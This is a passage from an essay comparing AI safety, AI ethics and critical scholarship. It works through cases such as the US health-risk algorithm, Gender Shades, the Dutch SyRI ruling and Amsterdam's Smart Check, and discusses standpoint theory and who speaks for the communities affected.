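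Safety researchers therefore rarely present racial harm as their own subject. Silva explains this with the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, whether a harm counts as a "catastrophe" or mere "bias" depends on who suffers it. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, which is that researchers who study racism already have journals, conferences and a vocabulary for it.

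Silva's findings fit less well with the idea that safety researchers overlook Black communities because they focus on catastrophic risks. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. But Silva did not include preprints or laboratory websites, where many safety researchers publish, so the sample may have missed papers on catastrophe.

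The same data offer some evidence on whether safety research crowds out ethics research. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and overtook ethics papers that year. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and papers naming Black communities rose from 7 to 24. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of all papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4 per cent. These figures do not show how much ethics research would have grown without competition from safety research.

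AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate how far each of 3,536 papers from both fields engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4 per cent as "disengagement". That term sounds more hostile than the finding is, because it covers any paper that never mentions the other field, including those with little reason to, such as a study of credit scoring that doesn't discuss rogue AI.

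Researchers have less excuse for ignoring some subjects, such as a safety filter that blocks Black users' ordinary speech. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some common ground between AI ethics and AI safety, since researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance. But only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two fields' concerns, and another 32 mainly attacked the other field.

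## What has each approach changed for the people affected?

To test the comparative claim, researchers would need to track what happened to people after computational, philosophical and critical studies of similar systems. They could record, for example, how many days defendants spent in jail or how many claimants received the money they were owed. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without each study, because courts and companies change their practices for many other reasons.

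Birhane and colleagues do not report what each approach changed for the people affected. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by reconstructing 40 campaigns to stop organisations from using an algorithm, but it analyses the events in each campaign and does not compare the critics' approaches. The remaining evidence is individual cases, which can't rank the approaches but do show who found a problem, who had the power to act on it, and whether anyone was better off afterwards.

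### The US health-risk algorithm

The widely used algorithm that passed over many Black patients selects people for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to it for their 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They compared its scores with the health records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

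The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the score understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, doctors' prejudices, and a distrust of medicine that some researchers trace to past abuses of Black patients.

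They then trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black under the algorithm that predicted cost and 26.7 per cent Black under the one that predicted chronic illness. A more widely quoted figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation in which they swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation is more useful for estimating the size of the problem than for predicting what a new algorithm would achieve.

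Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. After the study appeared, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sells the algorithm, had reproduced the result but called the researchers' conclusion misleading.

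The 84 per cent reduction was in the bias measured in a dataset. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues only hoped to include the improvement in a future version, and they reported no change in anyone's care. A fairer list may not be enough either. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that even if an algorithm allocates places equally, enrolment depends on whether staff can reach patients, speak their language and win their trust.

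There is now some evidence that changing the target can help patients. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. At first, all the clinics gave priority to contacting the patients most likely to need emergency or hospital care. In September 2024, some switched to the patients whom help was most likely to keep out of hospital. These aren't always the same people, since a comatose patient, for example, has a very high risk but can't use advice about medication. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than the others. The effect was similar across racial and ethnic groups.

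That would be a large benefit to poor patients from a purely computational change, but the result needs caution because the clinics were not chosen at random and some of the researchers work for Waymark, which provided the care and receives a share of the savings. Also, staff reached only 2,845 of the patients, and the estimated effect among those patients would account for about 64 of the 92 avoided visits. The rest would have to come from people who never received the service. Chance could explain this, since the margins of error are wide, but so could some other difference between the clinics.

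### Gender Shades and police face recognition

Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, also began with measurement. It tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess gender from photographs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the two researchers with exposing a hidden bias and bringing about fairer systems.

A later audit supports this, at least for the task tested. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that, on a new set of photographs, the gap in error rates between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had updated their programs after public audits. For Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, the gap was 19.10 points, similar to the gaps Buolamwini and Gebru originally found. Microsoft and Amazon might have improved without the audits, but the contrast with Clarifai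 makes it likely that public criticism helped.

The benefit may be narrow, though. Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task auditors had publicly tested them on, and *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders check. Misclassifying someone's gender usually does much less harm than wrongly matching their face to someone else's, which can lead to their arrest. Improving gender classification does not guarantee more accurate face matching.

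The audit also affected whether the police could have the technology at all. Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they later suspended the sale or use of face recognition. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each restricted their sales in June 2020, more than two years after the audit but about two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd set off mass protests. The audit gave the companies a reason they could cite, but the timing suggests that the protests prompted them to act.

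These limits are fragile. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Police unions have paid for lobbying against bans in other parts of the United States. The new laws and policies that Johnson and colleagues identified, which cover all kinds of algorithm, restrict use but not development, so a company can keep improving a product until a city lifts its restrictions. Face recognition also has supporters. In one survey, 60 per cent of Indian respondents approved of using it to identify protesters, and in Uganda, police and members of the ruling party praised a system they had bought from the Chinese company Huawei. Campaigners in New York, Jerusalem and Hyderabad have joined the international #BanTheScan campaign.

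### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

Critics of SyRI won in court without measuring any of its errors. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined records from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government kept its risk model secret, so outsiders could not have calculated a false positive rate. Civil rights organisations and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

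The principle contributed as much to this victory as the campaign did. Munn's criticism that ethical principles are toothless does not apply when a court can enforce them. But the organisations that sued also did what critical scholars recommend, by asking whether the state should have this power over its citizens at all.

People often confuse SyRI with another Dutch scandal, the childcare benefits affair. Johnson and colleagues describe a Dutch ruling against an algorithm that had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of poor residents, which sounds more like the benefits affair than SyRI. In the benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over it in 2021.

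The SyRI ruling also did not stop Dutch cities from scoring welfare claimants. Rotterdam had its own system, which it eventually suspended. A 2023 investigation found that the system was biased against women, parents and non-native speakers of Dutch. Amsterdam had begun designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and continued after the ruling.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

Smart Check, the welfare algorithm described earlier, was supposed to be different. Caseworkers in Amsterdam already screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official. Such scrutiny can be frightening. A person whom the Danish authorities had investigated for benefits fraud told Amnesty International that it was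 like "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

The city wanted fewer investigations and better-chosen ones. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, and left out gender and nationality. It also chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

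| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its data scientists then weighted past cases differently in training depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and the gap almost disappeared. But among people who had done nothing wrong, the gap between full-time parents and others grew.

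In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that deserved it. It probably flagged too many people partly because over half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they normally saw. That difference would not explain why the bias changed direction.

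The city, however, reports on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Some of the reversal could also be due to chance, because there were so few cases.

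Hilde Weerts, an algorithmic fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience fits this. After its first tests, the city had good reason to think it had solved the problem, and it learned otherwise only by using the model on people who needed money.

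In March 2022, two months before the city's first bias test, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop the project. It argued that searching everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that using age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but kept the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also called for an end to it in November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination.

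The council was right about the risk, but for 20 months it could not get its way. The pilot's unfavourable figures gave Groot Wassink a reason to drop the algorithm that he could defend in public. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the algorithm, even though the council objected to the system's purpose as well as its accuracy. Amsterdam discontinued the council in 2024.

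It isn't clear that claimants gained much. The city dropped a faulty algorithm but went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases, then postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, told the journalists that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and claimants' paperwork. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and one city councillor wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

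### A toolkit for community audits

Birhane and colleagues praise the toolkit that Krafft and co-authors developed with community organisers, so it is a natural example of critical work at its best. Katell, Dailey and colleagues, a team that included Krafft, describe an early version in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019).

The need for it became clear in Seattle, which passed a strong law in 2017 requiring the city to publish a list of its surveillance technologies and report on their effects. Members of the team studied how the law worked and found that the responsible staff did not consider anything on the list to be an algorithm, although several of the technologies used machine learning. A resident who wanted to object to a biased algorithm would therefore have had to persuade the city first that it was using one.

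The toolkit has three parts. A flowchart helps people without technical training work out whether a government system is automated or used for surveillance. A list of questions covers how the system might fail and how it might discriminate even when it works as intended. The third part is an interactive demonstration of face recognition. The team first planned the toolkit for government employees, but their civil rights partner persuaded them to write for activists instead. Community members found the data scientists' preferred explanations overwhelming, so the team had to simplify them while keeping them accurate.

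Affected communities thus had real influence over the toolkit's design. Katell and colleagues describe how they made it, but do not report that anyone cancelled a contract or changed a policy because of it. A version dated March 2020 was on the website of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, according to *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), so activists could at least find it. A tool like this might help a group win an argument at a council meeting years later without anyone recording the connection. But good participation does not guarantee a good result, so someone who thinks critical work benefits marginalised groups most would need to look for such effects.

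### Who supplied the evidence, and who supplied the pressure?

Critics' best evidence about hospitals and face analysis came from measurement, as did Amsterdam's stated reason to stop. Pressure usually came from other people, such as protesters, regulators and benefit recipients. Johnson and colleagues found the same combination elsewhere. They call large-scale audits highly effective, but in many of their cases, an organisation responded only once the criticism had become widely visible. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to halt the pilot two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, which had prompted a US senator to ask about racial bias.

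There are exceptions in both directions. The opponents of SyRI won without using any error rates. The manufacturer of the health algorithm started working on a remedy after researchers contacted it, before the study was public. A company may cooperate more readily when asked to change what a product predicts than when asked to withdraw it.

Credit for a result can't sensibly be divided between evidence and pressure when both were necessary. In Missouri, legal aid organisations worked with outside researchers and home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. The nurses filled in the assessments, which allowed the researchers to calculate who would lose care. If the figures would have gone unread without the campaign, and the campaign would have failed without the figures, then the whole result depended on both. A study that credited such a case to one approach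 would be misleading, and there may be many such cases.

The published record is also a poor sample. Johnson and colleagues chose 40 cases partly because enough public information existed to reconstruct them. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms (60 per cent), but campaigns in general probably succeed less often, because obscure campaigns that failed were less likely to leave a record. Johnson and colleagues also counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one user had dropped it. PredPol, a program that predicts crime, counts as abandoned even though only some of the dozens of police departments using it stopped.

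Unpublicized successes are missing too, so the record probably understates the benefits of the computational approach most. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that most audits are internal. If an engineer finds that a loan program rejects too many women and corrects it before release, no scandal or campaign follows, and researchers have nothing to study. A critical scholar who talks a hospital out of buying a bad system also leaves little trace, but there are many more engineers testing products than critical scholars advising buyers.

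Even in famous cases, the motive for a decision is often uncertain. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned algorithms in the sample, and few explained why publicly. Johnson and colleagues speculate that some reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections, never appeared in public sources.

### Failed campaigns and partial remedies

Some campaigns have changed little. In Jordan, critics objected to Takaful, an algorithm that decides which families get cash assistance. Officials refused to reveal which indicators of poverty it used, so outsiders could not test it properly, and it was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024. Gender Shades worked partly because anyone could send photographs to the companies' programs and see the results. Where a government controls both the data and the algorithm, critics may need a court that can force disclosure or officials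 willing to disclose them.

Courts can compel an organisation to act, but they are slow and expensive. In Idaho, people whose home care an algorithm had cut needed several years, 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees to reach a settlement that guaranteed their original budgets. This is one of the clearest benefits in these cases, because disabled people got back the help they had lost. They won it by claiming that the state had denied them due process, a principle about how governments should treat people, and by having lawyers and experts who could support the claim.

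Ending an algorithm usually does less for the people it has already harmed, as most owners in the sample did not reconsider past decisions. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands were exceptions. UK exam boards replaced students' algorithmic grades with their teachers' assessments after protests, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, a state court invalidated an algorithm that had sharply reduced home care hours for many disabled people. Three people who had sued received a settlement of $460,000, but hundreds of others who had lost care in the same way received no compensation.

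## Do critical scholars speak for the groups they write about?

The disabled people in Arkansas who lost home care knew something was wrong without a researcher telling them. They also knew which hours of the day they now spent without a carer, which the algorithm's designers would have had to ask them. Critical scholars rely heavily on this kind of knowledge, and many write on behalf of the people who have it. But a scholar can be right that a group is suffering and still be wrong about what its members want.

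### What standpoint theory claims

Standpoint theory explains why people subject to a system may know things about it that its designers do not. Nancy Hartsock, an American political theorist, adapted it from Marxism in 1983. Marxists had argued that workers could understand capitalism better than factory owners, because workers had to deal every day with problems that owners could ignore. Hartsock made a similar argument about women, who did unpaid work at home that men depended on but didn't have to think about.

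People with little power often have to understand the powerful to get by, but the powerful can do well without understanding them. Patricia Hill Collins used the term "outsiders within" for people such as Black domestic workers in the United States, who saw white families up close but never belonged to them. Similarly, a delivery courier may notice that her app offers her fewer trips after she turns one down. The app's designers could discover this too, but they have less reason to look because their pay does not depend on it.

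People do not gain this knowledge automatically by belonging to a group. Hartsock insisted that people have to achieve a standpoint, and the philosopher Alison Wylie has since defended the same view. The courier may at first blame the quiet afternoon on bad luck. She is more likely to discover the rule if she compares her experience with other couriers' and perhaps turns down a few trips to see what happens. If she never does this, she has the experience but not the standpoint. A programmer who spends months listening to couriers can also learn much of what they know.

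The advantage is also limited to certain subjects. The courier has no special insight into how the ranking model works, or whether couriers in another city are worse off. So whether a professor is Black or white does not by itself determine whether they are an authority on bail.

### Who gets into the room?

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, accepts standpoint theory but objects to a common way of applying it. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he describes the seemingly generous habit of deferring to people in the room who belong to the oppressed group under discussion. The problem is that schools, employers and immigration officials have already influenced who is in the room. For example, the people in a university seminar on prisons did well in exams and are rarely prisoners.

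Táíwò uses himself as an example. He grew up among Nigerian immigrants to the United States, whom immigration law had partly selected for their education, yet colleagues treated him as a spokesman for Black people with much harder lives. He calls the wider problem elite capture, a term from research on development aid, where well-connected locals often gain control of money meant for everyone. A company that wants to know how its hiring software affects Black applicants could make the same mistake by asking its Black engineers, because those engineers were all hired.

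He proposes instead to judge a political practice by what it achieves for people outside the room. When Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained about the water and officials told them it was safe. Listening to the residents respectfully would not have removed the lead from the water. Residents worked with outside scientists to collect and test samples, and officials found this evidence much harder to dismiss.

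Group members who are present can still be useful witnesses. The Black engineers may know more about racism at work than anyone else in the company, and the discussion would be worse without them. But Táíwò's argument is a reason to also find out who is missing.

### Whose lives does the research describe?

Much AI ethics research leaves out most of the world's population. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 416 papers from the FAccT conference between 2018 and 2022. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label for the narrow populations psychologists usually study. In 128 of the papers, the data was about people whose country could be identified. Of these, 84 per cent drew only on people in Western countries, who make up less than 12 per cent of the world's population, and 63 per cent drew only on people in the United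 States. Nine papers drew only on people outside the West.

These figures describe the people studied, not the researchers, and they depend heavily on a few old datasets. Ninety of the 128 papers used only existing data. Germany ranked second among countries largely because 13 papers reused the same German credit records. Septiandri and colleagues recommend collecting new data in neglected countries. Papers that collected new data studied slightly less Western populations, but the difference could be due to chance.

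The researchers are also concentrated in the United States. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, analysed 692 papers on AI bias and found that 48.7 per cent had a first author there, while 20 papers, about 3 per cent, had one in India. The US share was 58.3 per cent in general fairness research, which supplies many of the definitions and tests that specialists in medicine or language technology use. Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work in Nepal, worry that these methods will not suit other places. They point out that many Western cultures treat eye contact as a sign of confidence, while people in Japan may find it disrespectful. A video interview program that rewards eye contact could therefore treat Japanese men and women equally and still penalise both for avoiding eye contact out of respect.

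The location of computing research only partly explains this. According to *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), Asian institutions employ 10 per cent of researchers working on bias, fairness and ethics in language technology, compared with an average of 26.5 per cent across a range of other topics in the field. African institutions employ less than 1 per cent in both cases, and South American institutions employ none.

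However, an institution's address is only a rough guide to a researcher's standpoint. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) state that they all grew up in India and have experienced marginalisation there and in the West. They all list affiliations with American universities or companies, so a count by institution would treat their study as American. Táíwò could add that people who reach American research institutions are not a random sample of Indians.

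### Corporate influence at FAccT

Sponsors and employers also affect which questions researchers ask. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that technology companies use FAccT to certify their commitment to ethics, and that their presence keeps out people with first-hand experience of harm. At the time, nobody from a civil rights or activist organisation sat on the conference's executive committee.

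Their main example is a 2021 paper that audited a hiring program made by the company Pymetrics. The program scores job applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid the university researchers and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit found that the program met the four-fifths rule, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

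Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the result had been bad, but they do not show that the result was wrong, and the published version disclosed the funding. Their criticism of the audit's scope is stronger. The company had no reason to pay for answers to questions a rejected applicant might have asked, such as why she should have to resemble the current staff at all, or whether the software mainly protects employers from discrimination claims.

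*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), which the conference later commissioned itself, reports that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of what the conference cost, and that companies gave 71 per cent of it. A quarter of the steering committee had ties to companies that often act as sponsors. The committee rejected money from Google and Meta that year, but the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company.

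Refusing all corporate money could make the conference more exclusive. It spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants in 2022, and $80,000 on diversity scholarships and community speakers. Barocas and Hildebrandt also point out that foundations often owe their wealth to industry, and that academic conferences seeking foundation funding may divert money from civil society groups with fewer alternatives. Sponsorship is only one way industry can influence research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 papers on AI in general, found that Big Tech-funded work was becoming less common at leading conferences but more influential in citations.

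Young and colleagues want a registry of research funding, more open disagreement at the conference, and many more activists and advocates there, perhaps a majority. The registry seems clearly worthwhile. More activists would bring knowledge that the conference lacks, but elite capture can happen among activists too, because a campaigner who has a salary and a week free for a conference may be quite unlike the people she campaigns for.

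Working for a company does not determine what someone will write, either. Smith and colleagues, whose study of generative AI and Black communities was discussed earlier, include two Google researchers. They say this position offers insight but also constrains "what is easy to say and from where".

### What do people say when researchers ask them?

A survey can reach people who would never attend a conference. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey of 742 people in the United States by Haimson and three colleagues. They combined a nationally representative sample with extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants. They asked whether people viewed AI positively, expected it to improve their lives or work, and expected to use it.

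Nonbinary participants had the most negative attitudes. Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025) gives these averages on a seven-point scale, on which higher scores are more positive:

| Group | Average attitude to AI |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary participants | 3.84 |
| Transgender participants | 4.12 |
| Women | 4.96 |
| Men | 5.32 |

Disabled participants were also more negative than others, especially those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. The differences are large, but the two lowest averages are close to the middle of the scale. The University of Michigan School of Information's press release *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) says that for many marginalised Americans AI "feels like a threat". That may be true of many individuals, but the typical trans participant seems to have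 been closer to neutral.

The researchers expected Black participants to be more negative about AI than white ones, but found the opposite. Haimson warns that this does not show AI works well for Black communities, and suggests it may reflect a hopeful or pragmatic openness to technology. This is reasonable, but the same caution applies to groups who dislike AI. Nonbinary people's distrust does not by itself show that AI harms them. In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, Haimson says that AI works by putting things into categories, which many nonbinary people reject. This is a plausible explanation for their distrust, but it is his own and does not come from the participants' scores.

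Experience may shape people's views of AI more than identity does. Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate*, about Black women's trust in AI, reports support for the hypothesis that closeness to technology-related harm predicts negative views, and no significant link between those views and age. This is roughly what standpoint theory predicts. But researchers have often not asked people for their views. In *Promise or Peril?*, Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington note that few studies have examined what Black people think about AI in health care, where they already face widespread inequities.

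Public commentary is a poor substitute for asking members of a group what they think. In Smith and colleagues' comparison, 13 of the 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports recommended regulating generative AI. They write that none of the 91 research papers did, although their table shows five. Either way, the public sources recommended regulation much more often, but as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that those sources speak for Black people. Journalists and think tanks choose their stories for their own reasons. Only two of the 28 sources presented generative AI as purely beneficial, and both came from *Black Enterprise*, a business magazine aimed at Black readers. A reader of only the other 26 might not have predicted Haimson's result.

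Attitudes vary even more between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University's AI Index reported the following year, 83 per cent of respondents in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. But optimism does not always rise as income falls. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in wealthy South Korea.

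Ipsos also polls people online, and warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. This resembles the problem Táíwò describes, because a farm worker without internet access is missing from both the survey and the academic seminar.

### Is pessimism a Western luxury?

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, argues in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that Western critics wrongly assume everyone shares their pessimism about technology. Most of the world's young people live in the Global South, and Arora says many of them see digital technology as a way to learn, earn money, express themselves and have fun, and feel they can't give up on the future. A teenager whose relatives watch whom she meets may have more freedom online than offline. Arora wants designers to learn from these users and to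 take what they enjoy as seriously as their problems.

This argument is awkward for critical scholars, because they accuse philosophers of treating Western lives as universal. A scholar in Boston who assumes that people in Dhaka share her fears about AI makes the same mistake.

One reply is that people can have high hopes for a technology that treats them badly. Ghosh and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of people from 16 countries doing everyday things, such as cooking or going to work, with 25 images for each request. They then measured how similar these were to its pictures of a person from the same country with no activity specified. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries, all in the Global South. The activity changed what Westerners wore much more than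 what other people wore. For example, Americans playing golf wore golf clothes, but Egyptians on a flight wore the headdress of the pharaohs. The scores do not measure how much anyone minds, but they reveal a fault that a survey about the benefits of AI would miss.

People also judge a technology against what they have now. Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic may welcome a medical chatbot that a patient with a good doctor would refuse. Her approval suggests that the chatbot is better than nothing, but she might still prefer a doctor. When people reduce their wishes to fit what they can get, philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Critics should use this idea sparingly, because if they dismiss enthusiasm as adaptation but accept distrust as sound judgment, no survey could show that they have misjudged what people want.

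Members of the same group also disagree with each other. Septiandri and colleagues cite research from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where refusing to lend a phone can be socially unacceptable, particularly for women. A young man there may therefore have online privacy that his sister lacks. Ghosh and colleagues found that the image generator portrayed Indians from oppressed castes as poor and Indian Muslims in religious headgear whatever they were doing. "Young people in the Global South" and "the marginalised" are therefore both very broad categories to speak for.

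Critical scholars' reports of harms they have documented are therefore well supported, whether or not most of the group shares their opinion of AI. Their claims about what the group wants are much weaker if they haven't asked its members.

### Does participation solve the problem?

One remedy is to involve people directly, but Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that this can turn into exploitation. People who pick out traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human are helping to build AI, without pay and often without knowing that they are labelling data. Consultation can also exploit people. A company might invite disabled users to a workshop, use their ideas and publicise their attendance, while its managers still make every decision. Sloane and colleagues call this participation-washing. They want companies to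 recognise participation as work, and they distinguish this from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power.

Birhane reached similar conclusions in *Power to the People?* (2022), written with different co-authors, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind. They distinguish participation that improves a product's performance or the design process from participation that helps a community explore its own needs. One of their cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It kept control of the recordings instead of selling them to outside companies. The paper also cautions that participation cannot replace democratic government, and that no single account of a community's interests will suit all its members.

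Te Hiku Media ran the project, an advantage that most participants lack. Smith and colleagues found that 14 of the 91 research papers they reviewed involved Black communities, but only four asked people what they needed from generative AI. In all 14, someone else controlled the process, making them "participatory in method but not in authority", as Smith and colleagues put it. Similarly, Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could advise the city to stop Smart Check but could not force it to.

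The choice of participants matters as much as their powers. If a county holds an open meeting about a risk score, it will mostly hear from people with free evenings and some confidence in officials. It could instead randomly select people it jailed last year, pay those who agree to take part, and let them reject the contract for the score. They would know less about statistics than professional advocates, but the county could provide an independent expert to answer their questions.

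Even a well-chosen panel may disagree. Haimson says that developers should be willing to listen if a community says no to AI, but his survey suggests that nonbinary and Black employees of the same company might, on average, give different answers. For some systems, no one has to speak for the whole group. Haimson also recommends that employers and health care providers disclose when they use AI and let people opt out without penalty. One patient could then refuse an AI note-taker while the next accepts it. Opting out doesn't work for a face recognition camera on a public street, which has to scan everyone who passes.

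## Can critical scholarship keep up with AI systems and guide those who build and govern them?

Critical scholars can learn what harm an AI system does by asking the people it affects, but this usually won't show them how the system works or whether next year's version will do the same harm. Many of these scholars trained in the humanities, where the objects of study, such as novels and films, mostly stay the same after publication. AI products change after release, and some critics now think their own field lacks a method for studying them.

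### Three faults of method

In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) ask in what sense a chatbot is wrong if it answers a question incorrectly and then, when asked again, correctly. They complain that humanities scholars, themselves included, often judge a whole system by one embarrassing output. They call this "humanities red teaming", after the practice of hiring hackers to attack a system so that its owner can repair it. They describe three faults behind the habit and call them casuistries, because each stretches a theory or a generalisation to cases it does not fit.

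In the benchmark casuistry, a critic judges a probabilistic system by a single output. Offert and Dhaliwal trace this partly to a careless reading of Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a computer by having people question it in writing and guess whether it was human. Turing made a statistical prediction that one conversation could not test. He thought that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing correctly after five minutes.

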